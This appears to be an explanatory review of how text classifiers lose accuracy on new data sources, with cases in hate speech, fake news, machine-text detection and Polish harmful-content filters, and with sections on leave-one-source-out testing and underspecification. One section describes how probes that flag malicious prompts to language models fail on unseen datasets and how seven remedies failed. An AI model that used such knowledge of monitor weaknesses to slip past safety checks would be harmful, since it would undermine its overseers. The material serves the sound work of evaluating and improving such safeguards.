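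AUC does not depend on the class mix, so it gives a cleaner comparison between datasets. In *xList-Hate*, Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned encoders and larger language models on one dataset and tested them on four others. After training on HateXplain, a set of about 20,000 posts, BERT had an AUC of 0.87 on HateXplain's own test split and 0.69 on average elsewhere. Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, went from 0.92 to 0.86. Larger models usually lost less, but Mistral, with 24 billion parameters, fell from 0.92 to 0.66, even though it had scored slightly higher than Gemma on the HateXplain test split. When they trained the same Mistral model on a larger and broader dataset, its AUC barely fell.

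*PersonaHate* (2026) calls poor transfer between datasets a common failure mode of hate-speech detectors, and *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) reports limited progress on models that cope with unseen domains.

### Fake news from one kind of publisher, real news from another

In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) examined ISOT, a widely used dataset on which classifiers routinely score above 0.98. It combines 21,417 genuine articles from the news agency Reuters with 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checking organisations had flagged. No publisher appears in both classes, so a rule about truth and a rule about house style give the same answer on every article, and the training data cannot be used to distinguish them.

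Verma mainly used simple linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each word or pair of adjacent words, so their predictions are easy to trace to individual words or pairs. As a check on the procedure, Verma also shuffled the labels at random. AUC fell to 0.497, close to the 0.5 expected if the code isn't leaking label information.

Each article has a subject field, which is "politicsNews" or "worldnews" for genuine articles and one of six other values for fake ones. A classifier given only this field had an F1 of 1.000. Any study that includes the field as an input has therefore measured nothing about the articles. A classifier given only the text can't use the field directly, so this result alone doesn't explain its score.

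Two other leaks do affect the text. The tag "(Reuters)" appears in 99.2% of the genuine articles and almost none of the fake ones. The collection also contains thousands of duplicates. If nobody removes them before shuffling, 1,739 of the 8,978 test articles (19.4%) also appear word for word in the training split. Verma looked only for exact copies, so the real overlap may be larger.

Removing the duplicates and the agency's name from ISOT lowered F1 only slightly, from 0.9935 to 0.9814. In the hate-speech data, removing copies from the test set had lowered the score by 15 points. Duplicates inflate a score only if the classifier would otherwise get the copied texts wrong, and on ISOT it gets nearly everything right without them.

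So the remaining text must still give the classes away. Verma looked for the source of the signal in two ways. One was to shrink the training set:

| Training articles | F1 |
|---|---|
| 135 | 0.680 |
| 271 | 0.870 |
| 543 | 0.933 |
| 2,717 | 0.958 |
| 27,177 | 0.981 |

With 2% of the training articles, the classifier reached 95% of its final score. Verma argues that performance on tasks that require real inference doesn't usually level off after a few hundred examples.

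The other check was to delete the words with the largest weights and retrain. F1 was still 0.960 without the top 100 words and 0.926 without the top 1,000. The deleted words included "said" and the names of weekdays, which are typical of agency reports, and "video", "featured" and "getty", which come from web pages and photo credits. Few of these words have anything to do with whether a story is true. Filtering words could not remove the signal because it is spread so widely across the writing style.

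### Separating the class mix from the ranking

To test whether this signal would hold when the subject changed, Verma trained on some subject values and tested on others. The training pool combined genuine articles on US politics with fake ones from three categories. The test set combined genuine world news with fake articles from the other three. Verma took the validation articles from the training pool, as a developer without labels for the new subjects would have to.

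This also cut the share of fake articles from 46% in the random test split to 12% in the new one, which lowers F1 by itself. Verma therefore reported several measures. The first was F1 at the threshold the classifier would use in practice. The second was the best F1 that any threshold could have given, which shows how much of the loss comes from a misplaced threshold. For the third, Verma kept all the fake test articles, randomly discarded genuine ones until fake articles again made up 46%, and averaged the F1 over 20 repeats. Verma also reported average precision and AUC to check the ranking.

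The table gives the results for the linear classifier with the best validation score. The last column gives its results when it was trained on earlier articles and tested on later ones.

| | Random split | New subjects | Later articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fake articles | 46.1% | 11.9% | 11.3% |
| F1 at the threshold in use | 0.9905 | 0.8067 | 0.9774 |
| F1 at the best threshold | 0.9918 | 0.8887 | 0.9809 |
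| F1 with the class mix matched | 0.9905 | 0.9427 | 0.9914 |
| Average precision | 0.9995 | 0.9475 | 0.9964 |
| AUC | 0.9995 | 0.9872 | 0.9993 |

On new subjects F1 fell by 18.4 points, and matching the class mix recovered 13.6 of them. Verma attributes most of the fall to the changed mix and a misplaced threshold, but the mix could not have caused it alone. On the random split the classifier wrongly flagged 0.6% of genuine articles. If that rate and recall had stayed the same, F1 at the new mix would still be about 0.97, close to the score on later articles, which have almost the same mix. On the new subjects the false-positive rate was about 5.5%, nearly ten times as high. The extra false positives lowered F1 so much because few of the articles were fake.

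The ranking also got worse. Average precision fell by 5.2 points, which Verma treats as the true loss in ability to tell the classes apart. Average precision depends somewhat on the class mix, but the mix hardly changed in the later articles, so it explains little of the fall. The share of pairs in which a genuine article scores above a fake one, calculated from AUC, rose from 0.05% to 1.3%.

The date split would have falsely reassured a developer. The publishers' styles hardly changed over the period, which was mostly 2016 and 2017, so the shortcut based on them worked as well on later articles as on earlier ones. A time-ordered test can reveal only shortcuts that stop working during the period it covers.

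In Verma's test on new subjects, the subject values also stand for different sections and sub-publications, so the drop in performance can't be attributed to topic alone.

### A stronger model that fell further

Verma repeated the tests with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, using the same articles and splits. It beat the linear classifier on the random split, with an F1 of 0.9993, but its F1 fell to 0.26 on new subjects. There it caught nearly every fake article but also labelled about 77% of the genuine world news as fake. Average precision fell by 12.9 points to 0.871. With the class mix matched, its F1 was 0.69, compared with 0.94 for the linear classifier.

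A better threshold would have raised DistilBERT's F1 to 0.80, but finding it requires labelled articles on the new subjects. The model's validation F1 was 0.9995, so validation did not reveal the problem. When Verma trained the model with five random seeds, validation F1 was close to 1 each time, F1 on new subjects averaged 0.26, and average precision was always below the linear classifier's.

Verma concludes that the model used its extra capacity to learn the publishers' styles more precisely. The results fit that explanation, but they come from one model trained with one standard recipe. In hate-speech tests by Girón and colleagues, the larger models mostly lost less performance than small encoders did, so greater capacity doesn't always make the drop worse.

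Verma's last test used LIAR, a set of 1,267 short political statements with ratings from the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. Classifiers trained on all of ISOT had an AUC between 0.54 and 0.57, little better than guessing. None was as accurate as a program that called every statement true. These results are strong evidence that the classifiers hadn't learned a general way to recognise falsehood, but they don't isolate the effect of a new source, because the length of the texts changed too. The statements average 18 words and the ISOT articles 415, and a single sentence gives little information to a classifier that relies on the style of whole articles.

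### Checks to run before release

These audits explain why particular scores are high, but two striking cases can't establish how often deployed classifiers depend on similarly flawed data. Researchers audit public datasets, usually popular ones with scores that look too good, and companies seldom publish the data behind their own systems.

An auditor also needs information that many datasets leave out. The public version of the SemEval data, for example, has no user identifiers. Arango and colleagues asked the organisers which tweets shared an author, but the organisers declined to say, citing privacy law and the view that detection should concern language and not users. A company can often audit its own data more easily because it already has customer numbers and dates.

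Most of the checks are cheap. Verma's whole study of linear classifiers took about twelve minutes on one ordinary processor.

- **Metadata-only baseline.** Train a classifier on everything except the text, such as the date, the channel, the length and the name of the person who labelled it. For the energy supplier's complaints classifier, length alone would have scored 95%. A high score isn't always a fault, because messages sent at three in the morning may really be urgent more often. The developers have to judge whether the link will last.
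- **Duplicate count.** Report how many test texts also occur in training, and remove the copies before splitting. Any oversampling should come after the split.
- **Small-sample baseline.** Verma suggests training on 1% or 2% of the data. In a set of 4,000 messages, 2% is 80, of which only about eight would be urgent, so a small project should use larger fractions, such as a tenth and a quarter. A score that is already near its maximum means the task is easy, perhaps for a good reason. Sorting sports news from recipes doesn't need many examples either.
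- **Grouped split.** Put all the texts from one author, publisher or subject on the same side of the split, and compare the result with the random split.

A grouped split works only if each class comes from several groups. No split of the users in the Waseem and Hovy dataset could have tested the racist class properly, because one person wrote nearly all of it. In ISOT, holding out the only publisher of genuine articles would leave none to train on, so the articles had to be split by subject instead. Developers then need different data. For fake news, Verma suggests collecting retracted or corrected articles from a single outlet, so that the publisher's style no longer reveals the label.

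## Tests that hold out a whole source of data

A team with labelled texts from several sources can hold out each source in turn, train a classifier on the rest, and test it on the held-out source. Researchers call this leave-one-source-out testing, or leave-one-dataset-out testing when the sources are published datasets. It is stricter than Verma's split of ISOT by subject, in which the same agency wrote the genuine articles in both the training and test sets.

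### One round for each source

Suppose the energy supplier has 1,000 labelled messages from each of five sources: its web form, its app, email, web chat and typed-up letters. The test has four steps.

1. The developers set aside all the letters.
2. They train a classifier on the 4,000 messages from the other four sources, and use only those messages to choose its settings and threshold.
3. They score the classifier on the letters.
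4. They repeat this for each of the other sources, training a new classifier each time, and end up with five scores.

For comparison, they run ordinary five-fold cross-validation on the same 5,000 messages. Each classifier again trains on 4,000 messages, but these now include about 800 letters. The difference between the two average scores estimates how much the ordinary score depends on training on other messages from the same source.

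According to *The out-of-source error in multi-source cross validation-type procedures* (2016), Geras and Sutton described this arrangement in 2013 as a common procedure for data from several sources. In *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (2024), Leinonen, Wong and colleagues checked how well it predicts performance on a new source, using 103,438 heart recordings from five sources. They set one source aside, ran ordinary and leave-one-source-out cross-validation on the other four, and compared each estimate with the AUC on the fifth. They did this for every source and four types of model. Ordinary cross-validation overestimated AUC by 0.04 to 0.11 on average, depending on the model. The average error of leave-one-source-out cross-validation was between −0.03 and 0.004.

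But an average error near zero can hide large errors in both directions. One model had an average error of −0.006, yet its errors had a standard deviation of 0.14. Leinonen and colleagues also expect the method to underestimate performance slightly, because each classifier trains on one source fewer than the version the team will release. In ordinary cross-validation, developers can reduce this effect by using more folds, but here they would need data from more sources.

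The class mix can also vary greatly between sources. *Beyond the Fold* (2026), a study of classifiers for facial movements, reports that one movement had a prevalence of 65% in one dataset and 1% in another. When F1 or precision differs between such sources, the difference is partly due to class mix.

### Malicious prompts from 18 datasets

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) applied the method to classifiers that flag malicious prompts to language models. Fomin combined 18 public datasets, totaling 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and trained linear probes on the activations of four open models. One dataset had only 114 prompts and closely resembled another, so Fomin merged the two, which left 17 datasets to hold out. The table gives the AUC over all prompts.

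| Model | Cross-validation | Dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

An ordinary held-out test would not have revealed the problem. The Llama probe had an AUC of 0.997 on the official test splits that six of the datasets provide. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn, the share of pairs in which a harmless prompt scored higher than a malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

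On the six datasets with official test splits, the probe's accuracy was between 1 and 25 points lower when it had trained on nothing from the dataset being tested. One of the six consists entirely of harmless office emails. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of them when it had trained on other emails from the collection, and 17.4% when it had not. The two figures come from different samples, but each sample contains thousands of emails, so chance can't explain the difference.

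Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts. As with ISOT, a probe can label these prompts correctly by recognising their source. Accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five of the six datasets that contain both classes, so recognising the source doesn't explain the whole loss. Part of the loss comes from the fixed threshold of 0.5. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 between datasets, and a team can't find it for a new source without labelled prompts from it.

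The 105,000 prompts are well above the small range, but the individual sources have between 400 and 15,000 each, and six have about 1,000 or fewer. Each probe trained on at least 90,000 prompts and could still fail on a new source. A team with 5,000 texts can't estimate its own gap from these results, but it also shouldn't expect more texts from the same few sources to close it.

### Recognising the dataset

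Fomin trained another classifier to identify, from the activations, which dataset each prompt came from. It was right for 89.1% of prompts, whereas always naming the largest dataset would be right for about 14%. Accuracy rose to 96.6% with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero for any given text. Each number is meant to correspond to one recognisable concept.

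As Rosenfeld and Garg pointed out about error bounds, an obvious difference between two sources can be harmless. The dataset classifier's accuracy is evidence that a probe could use a prompt's origin, but not that it does. Fomin therefore also measured how much the probe's weights depend on single datasets. Let *w_j* be the weight of feature *j* in a probe trained on all the datasets, and *w_j*(−*i*) its weight after retraining without dataset *i*. The feature's retention is

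*r_j* = min over *i* of [*w_j*(−*i*) / *w_j*].

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe. The weight falls to 0.4 when Fomin removes one particular dataset, but stays between 1.8 and 2.1 when any other is removed. The feature's retention is then 0.4/2.0, or 0.2. A retention near 1 means that no single dataset accounts for the weight, and a negative retention means that the weight changes sign when one of the datasets is removed.

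Fomin classed features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. They made up 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights for Llama, and 22 of 50 for Gemma. The count depends heavily on the cut-off. For Llama, it would be 7 at 0.3 and 28 at 0.7. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active much more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so a simple comparison of the two classes would not have identified them as shortcuts.

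However, low retention is weak evidence of a shortcut. A feature that detects a real type of malicious request will also lose its weight if only one dataset contains that type. Related features can take over each other's weight without changing the predictions much. When Fomin removed the 14 features, the average AUC on left-out datasets with both classes fell only from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

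### Seven remedies that failed

Fomin then tried seven standard ways to make a classifier less dependent on its sources. The table shows how each changed accuracy on left-out datasets, in percentage points. Fomin tested the last one on Gemma and the others on Llama.

| Remedy | Change |
|---|---|
| Train against a second network that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
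| Weight prompts by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weight prompts by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless prompts within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Set the 22 shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

Removing the 16 directions that identify the dataset is the most informative of these failures. Removing 16 random directions changed accuracy by only 0.02 points, so the loss came from removing the dataset-identifying directions in particular. Removing them raised accuracy by 21 points on one dataset and lowered it by 34 on another. Fomin concludes that the information identifying a dataset partly overlaps with the information identifying a malicious prompt, which would explain why a team can't simply delete the dataset information. Fomin didn't tune the remedies exhaustively, so better settings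 may exist.

### Detectors of machine-written text

In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that separate human writing from the output of language models. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on MAGE, a benchmark that covers ten domains such as news summaries and reviews. In each round they trained on nine domains and tested on the tenth. The machine texts came from the same set of 27 language models throughout, so the main difference between training and test data was the kind of text.

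AUC fell from 0.982 on the ordinary test split to an average of 0.934 on left-out domains. The drop was larger at the very low false-positive rate needed for a detector used to accuse people of not writing their own work. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of human texts, the detector caught 59% of machine texts, down from 80%, and only 27% on the hardest domain.

AUC understates the loss because it averages the detection rate over every false-positive rate, including rates that nobody would accept. Suppose 5% of human texts score above every machine text, and the other 95% score below every machine text. The AUC is then 0.95, but a threshold that flags only 1% of human texts is above every machine text's score, so the detector catches no machine text.

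Shen and colleagues ran a similar test when they moved detectors from one benchmark to another, which changed both the kind of text and the language models that wrote it. The table shows results for one detector, fine-tuned on only 1,000 texts from a benchmark called MIRAGE.

| Tested on | AUC | Machine texts caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 0.976 | 78.4% |
| Peer reviews | 0.995 | 89.1% |
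| Theses, abstracts and similar academic text | 0.920 | 4.2% |
| MAGE | 0.605 | 11.9% |

Another detector had an AUC of 0.949 on the peer reviews and caught 83% of the machine-written texts, so detectors with similar AUCs can have detection rates as different as 4% and 83%. The MIRAGE detector also scored higher on the peer reviews than on its own test split, so a new source doesn't always lower the score.

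Even the average of 59% on left-out domains is optimistic for a detector in use, because achieving it requires resetting the threshold with known human texts from the new domain. With a fixed threshold of 0.95 on the predicted probability that a text is machine-written, the detector would have wrongly flagged 60% of the human texts in left-out domains. AUC stayed high because most machine texts scored even higher than these human texts.

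Training on more sources didn't reliably solve the problem. When Shen and colleagues trained on three benchmarks and tested on a fourth, the best pooled detector beat the best single one on only two of the four, although they could identify the best single detector only in hindsight. Adapting the MAGE detector with ten labelled texts per class from the new domain, then combining the adapted version with the original, raised the detection rate from 59% to 69%. The results for individual domains are imprecise because the experiments used a single random seed and, with 500 human texts per domain, the 1% threshold depends on the five highest-scoring texts.

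### When the best validation score goes with the worst result elsewhere

Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, fine-tuned a Polish encoder on 26,248 texts to detect five categories of harmful content. They compared three versions on their validation split and on Gadzi Język, a separate set of 520 harmful Polish prompts. They fitted thresholds on part of that set and measured macro-averaged F1 on the other 348 prompts.

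| Version | Validation | Gadzi Język |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9111 | 0.699 |
| More weight on rare categories | 0.9136 | 0.656 |
| Average over all tokens instead of one summary token | 0.9138 | 0.606 |

The versions rank in exactly the opposite order on Gadzi Język and on the validation set, so a team that chose by validation score would have released the version that did worst on Gadzi Język. Górski and colleagues conclude that developers must select for robustness directly.

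But the evidence for a real trade-off is thin. The validation scores differ by less than 0.3 points. On Gadzi Język, the 95% confidence interval for the original version runs from 0.49 to 0.80, which includes the scores of both other versions. One category has only four positive examples but counts for a fifth of the average. Górski and colleagues had also used this benchmark to choose the original version, which gives that version an advantage. On four other public Polish datasets, the version with more weight on rare categories beat the original once and lost three times, by at most about five points. The results do support the narrower conclusion that such small differences in validation score don't indicate which version will do better on other data.

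They also found that a test dataset can end up in the training data unnoticed. They had considered using a benchmark called PL-Guard as an outside test, until they ran a text-matching check and found 899 of its 900 texts in their training data. Their classifier's near-perfect score on the benchmark therefore reflected memorization of those texts.

### Public datasets and real traffic

One objection to all these tests is that a public dataset may differ from the training data more than real traffic would, or in ways that real traffic never would. The clearest example is a difference in labelling rules. At the same thresholds, the Polish classifier wrongly flagged 5.5% of the safe texts in its own validation data and 85.5% of the "neutral" posts in BAN-PL, a collection from a Polish social network. BAN-PL counts a post as harmful if moderators removed it, and many of the posts they left up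 are full of profanity, which this classifier learned to flag. Much of the apparent error therefore comes from a different definition of harmful, but not all of it can, because Bielik Guard, a rival classifier, wrongly flagged only 23% of the same posts.

Results on real traffic are rarer, but some exist for Bielik Guard, a classifier that Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) trained on 6,285 texts. A small version caught 56% of the harmful content in the Gadzi Język dataset. On 3,000 randomly chosen prompts from real users, it flagged 85, and annotators judged 66 of those flags correct, a precision of 78%. The team couldn't calculate recall because annotators read only the prompts that at least one of the compared classifiers had flagged. The traffic test therefore doesn't show whether the 56% figure underestimates the share of harmful content the classifier catches in real use.

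A ranking on public datasets can be misleading. Górski and colleagues found that HerBERT-PL-Guard had a higher F1 than Bielik Guard on all four of their public datasets. On the real prompts that Wróbel and colleagues collected, HerBERT-PL-Guard flagged about 65 prompts correctly, almost the same number as Bielik Guard, but it flagged 141 wrongly, compared with 19 for Bielik Guard. Annotators judged each classifier by its own definition of harm, so the counts aren't strictly comparable. Still, the ranking depends on the proportion of harmful texts, and most of the real prompts were harmless.

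Holding out a source can make a test too pessimistic, but the test can also be too optimistic, because public datasets can resemble each other more than real traffic resembles any of them. Fomin had two datasets of plainly worded harmful requests. The Llama probe's accuracy on them was 71% when each was left out separately and 45% when both were left out together. When only one was left out, the other still supplied similar examples.

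### What the scores estimate

Leave-one-source-out scores estimate average performance on new sources similar to those in the collection. The sample size for that estimate is the number of sources. Fomin's 95% interval for the Llama probe's AUC, 0.911 to 0.915, is narrow because it is based on 105,000 prompts. But accuracy on the 17 left-out datasets averaged 80.6%, with a standard deviation of 16 points. If those datasets were a random sample of possible sources, the 95% interval for the average would be about 72% to 89%, and accuracy on one further source could be anywhere from about 45% to 100%.

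The energy supplier would have only five scores. If four were near 90% and the one for letters were 62%, the average of about 84% would not describe any of its channels. The low score would be more useful because it shows why the supplier should label some messages from any new channel before relying on the classifier there. If the supplier expects no new channels, separate scores on held-out messages from each existing channel are more relevant, because the released version will have trained on all five.

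The method cannot measure drift within a familiar source, such as web-form messages that change between spring and autumn. It also cannot identify the cause of a low score, because topic, format, class mix and labelling rules can all change with the source.

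## Experiments that vary the random seed, the model and the amount of data

A small training set may be one of several causes of a low score on a held-out source. Researchers can check this by training many classifiers that differ only in the number of training texts and testing them all on the same shifted data. They can also vary only the type of model or only the random seed.

The seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator. In fine-tuning, it determines the starting weights of the classification head and the order of the training texts, both of which are unrelated to the task.

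### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the same data, changing only the classifier's initial weights and the order of the training examples. The task was natural language inference, in which a model receives two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They trained on MNLI, which has about 393,000 labelled training pairs, far more than a small project would have. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's development set.

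McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a set of simple sentence pairs that expose common shortcuts. One pair is "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". The first sentence doesn't imply the second, though both contain the same words. When two sentences in MNLI share many words, the first tends to imply the second, so a model can score well by counting shared words, but that rule gives the wrong answer on the HANS pair.

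The table gives the accuracy of the 100 models on four kinds of HANS pair where the word-counting rule is always wrong. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

| First sentence of an example pair | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
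| The senators were helped by the managers. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

An accuracy far below 50% means that a model is applying a wrong rule, not guessing. In the first three rows, the seed alone determined how consistently a model applied that rule. In the last row, all 100 models failed.

These figures show that models with the same held-out score can have learned different things. This happened even with a training set as large as MNLI, so adding data does not by itself prevent it. McCoy and colleagues suggest training sets that cover more kinds of sentence, or models with stronger built-in preferences among the rules that fit the data. The figures don't estimate an error rate in use, because the test sentences were chosen to make one shortcut fail and ordinary text is not.

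A small project could not have ranked the 100 models by held-out accuracy. On average, two of the models gave the same label to 93.1% of the development pairs, so the difference between their scores on a test split of 500 texts would have a standard error of up to 1.2 points. That is as large as the gap between the best and worst of the 100.

### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models with equally good held-out scores. These models may still behave differently on other data, and the procedure picks one of them arbitrarily.

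Underspecification differs from a case where the data favour the wrong rule. In the energy supplier's complaints data, length predicted the label better than content did, so training for the highest held-out score favours a classifier that relies on length, whatever the seed. When the training procedure is underspecified, a good rule and a bad one get the same held-out score, and which one the model learns depends on chance.

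The spread between seeds helps to show whether poor performance on shifted data comes from the data collection or the training run. If every seed does badly, as Verma's five DistilBERT runs did on new subjects in ISOT, the data collection is the more likely cause. If some seeds do much better than others, the same data can produce a better classifier, but the held-out score won't show which one it is.

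D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned five copies of BERT Large, each pretrained from a different random seed, 20 times each on MNLI. The 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on new pairs from the same genres of text. The rank correlation between this score and accuracy on HANS was 0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.27. A correlation of 1 would mean that the models rank in the same order on both tests, and 0 that the two rankings are unrelated. For sentences with spelling mistakes, the correlation was 0.40, so the score on new pairs was somewhat useful for predicting accuracy on those sentences.

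The correlations are low partly because all the held-out scores lie within one percentage point of each other. Even with nearly 10,000 test pairs, the standard error of each score is about 0.4 points, so much of the ranking is noise. The result applies to choosing between nearly equal models, not to comparing a model with 84% held-out accuracy to one with 60%.

The models' ranks on one stress test were also only weakly related to their ranks on most of the others. A team therefore can't assume that the model that does best on one kind of change, such as misspelling, will also do well on the rest.

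The pretraining seed mattered too. The five pretrained copies differed by up to 3.35 points on StereoSet, a test for social stereotypes, which is more than the gap between the top six models on the test's public leaderboard, even though those six differed in size, design and training data. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress-test result applies to one trained model, not to its design or training method. If the energy supplier retrains its classifier with a new seed, it needs to repeat its test on app messages, even if the training messages are the same.

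In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) formally define underspecification and measure it by the share of possible models that fit both the training and the validation data but give different answers on shifted data. Taken literally, the definition is too strict, because it requires every pair of these models to disagree on nearly every input. With two labels, at least two of any three models must agree on each input. But the paper's main conclusion doesn't depend on the exact measure. A team can't use validation accuracy to choose between models that all score well on it, so the team needs either labelled examples of the shifted data or knowledge of which features matter.

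Teney and colleagues also propose finding the alternatives by training several models together and penalising them for responding to the same features of an input. They tried this on images and on questions about images, not on text classifiers. Someone still has to choose among the resulting models.

### Does less training data mean a larger loss?

Training on less data could either increase or reduce a classifier's reliance on spurious patterns. In a small training set, more words match a class by chance, but a model that has seen few examples has also had less opportunity to learn the peculiarities of the larger collection. For example, the word "cat" tends to appear in contradictions in one popular inference dataset, but a model can't learn this if "cat" never occurs in its training sample.

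In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) ran a simulation in which a small training set caused a classifier to rely on a shortcut. Each artificial example had 1,026 features. One was enough to classify every example correctly, one was a shortcut that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and the other 1,024 were noise. Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, put considerable weight on the shortcut until it had thousands of training examples.

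With few examples, the classifier can fit the training set without relying much on the reliable feature. It can use the shortcut for the 90% of examples where it works and fit the exceptions with accidental patterns in the noise. A training set of 200 examples contains only about 20 exceptions, but one of 10,000 contains about 1,000, which is too many to fit this way.

More data helped in the simulation because the data contained exceptions. In ISOT, no publisher appears in both classes, so ten times as many articles from the same publishers would still contain no exceptions.

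Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2023) studied a related question on real text in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* They call one model more sample-efficient than another if it reaches the same in-distribution accuracy with fewer training examples, and more robust if it is more accurate on other data when both have the same in-distribution accuracy. They used 14 datasets covering sentiment, natural language inference and question answering, and trained each model on samples of different sizes. They then interpolated between the results to compare models at equal in-distribution accuracy.

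The researchers made three changes that can reduce the number of examples a model needs. The first was prompt-based fine-tuning, which turns classification into filling in a missing word, such as the word after "It was" when that phrase is added to the end of a review. The other two were using a larger pretrained model and using more pretraining text.

| Change | Fewer examples needed | More robust on average |
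|---|---|---|
| Prompt-based fine-tuning | Yes, with very small training sets | Yes, with very small training sets |
| Larger pretrained model | Yes | For sentiment only |
| More pretraining text | Yes | For sentiment and inference, not for question answering |

The benefit of prompt-based fine-tuning disappeared at about 130 training examples for sentiment and 1,000 for inference, so most projects with a few thousand labelled texts would gain nothing from it. There are also exceptions to the averages. When Liu and colleagues trained models on single sentences from film reviews and tested them on full-length reviews, larger models did better on the sentences but no better on the reviews. They attribute this to the difference in length, which larger models did not handle any better.

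This experiment shows that learning from fewer examples and coping with distribution shift are separate abilities. It does not show that a given model loses more accuracy under shift when it is trained on less data. Higher in-distribution accuracy usually came with higher out-of-distribution accuracy, so cutting the training set would normally lower both.

*Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured how closely accuracy on other datasets follows accuracy on the training dataset. The experiments varied the number of training examples, the number of training steps, the size of the model and the share of its weights that training could change. For sentiment classification, the relationship was linear, but accuracy on other datasets rose by less than one point for each point gained on the training dataset, so the gap between the two widened as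 both improved.

The pattern differed on other tasks. In natural language inference, accuracy on other datasets mostly fell at first as in-distribution accuracy rose, and improved only once the model was fairly accurate in distribution. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models first learn a distracting task, such as spotting shared words, and later the real one. In one test of toxicity detectors, accuracy on the shifted texts fell steadily as in-distribution accuracy rose. An automated attack had generated those texts to fool a classifier, so ordinary changes in traffic are unlikely to have the same effect.

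These experiments changed four things, so they don't isolate the effect of training-set size. But for a task like the supplier's, the sentiment results suggest that labelling another 4,000 spring messages would probably raise the autumn score somewhat, though by less than the held-out score.

### Choosing a version with very few examples

Small datasets can also leave developers unable to tell which version of a classifier is best, even for texts like those in the dataset. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) tested how well cross-validation picks the best version when there are only 32 labelled examples in total.

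They fine-tuned a language model on eight standard tasks and considered 16 combinations of two settings: the length of training and the share of words hidden from the model during training. The table gives the average score over the tasks for different ways of choosing a combination.

| Choice of settings | Average score |
|---|---|
| Worst combination | 69.4 |
| Random choice | 73.9 |
| Cross-validation on the 32 examples | 73.0 |
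| Best combination, chosen with many more labels | 77.2 |

Cross-validation did slightly worse than choosing at random, probably only because of noise. At 74% accuracy, a score from 32 examples has a standard error of about 8 points, as large as the gap between the worst and best combinations.

Perez and colleagues found a similar result when they used five labelled examples to choose the wording of a prompt. For most of the models they tried, the chosen prompt beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time, and using up to 40 examples did not clearly improve this. A preliminary analysis suggested that it takes several thousand examples to choose better-than-average settings for the fine-tuned model.

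Deployed classifiers are usually trained on well over 32 examples. With 500 validation messages, the supplier can reject a version that is five points worse than another, but not one that is half a point worse. More validation messages would solve this problem, but not the one in the BERT experiment, where testing on nearly 10,000 development pairs did not show which models handled swapped sentences.

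### Pretrained models and their predecessors

Pretrained models, which spread after 2018, reduced the loss of performance under some kinds of shift. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared BERT and its relatives with older designs on seven datasets, each split by type of text or paired with a similar dataset from another source. When rating how similar two sentences are in meaning, an older recurrent network lost over 35% of its performance on new kinds of text, while RoBERTa improved slightly.

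Larger versions of BERT did not lose less performance under distribution shift than smaller ones. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate BERT, sometimes lost more. RoBERTa was more robust than BERT Large, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest its larger pretraining dataset as one likely reason. They could not fully explain the advantage of pretrained models.

They trained BERT on the MNLI pairs that came from telephone conversations. It scored 81.4% on other telephone pairs, 82.3% on pairs from letters and 80.8% on pairs from face-to-face conversations. BERT therefore lost almost nothing when the genre changed, although a BERT model trained for the same task can get every swapped sentence in HANS wrong. Presumably sharing many words is a useful clue in both telephone calls and letters but a misleading one in HANS. How much a classifier loses depends on whether the rules it relies on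 still hold in the new texts, so no single figure can describe its robustness.

Yuan and colleagues criticised earlier tests for using datasets that were too much alike. They trained a T5 model, another pretrained transformer, on 30,000 Amazon reviews labelled positive, neutral or negative. It scored 90.9% on other Amazon reviews and 92.7% on film reviews from IMDb, but 49.9% on tweets. The IMDb set is easier because it has no neutral reviews, but a team that tested only on it would have concluded that the classifier transfers well.

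They also tried five training methods meant to improve robustness, including adding altered copies of the training texts and combining models. In every task, each method failed to beat ordinary fine-tuning on at least one dataset. The most successful method, which trains the model on slightly perturbed embeddings, helped on just over half the datasets.

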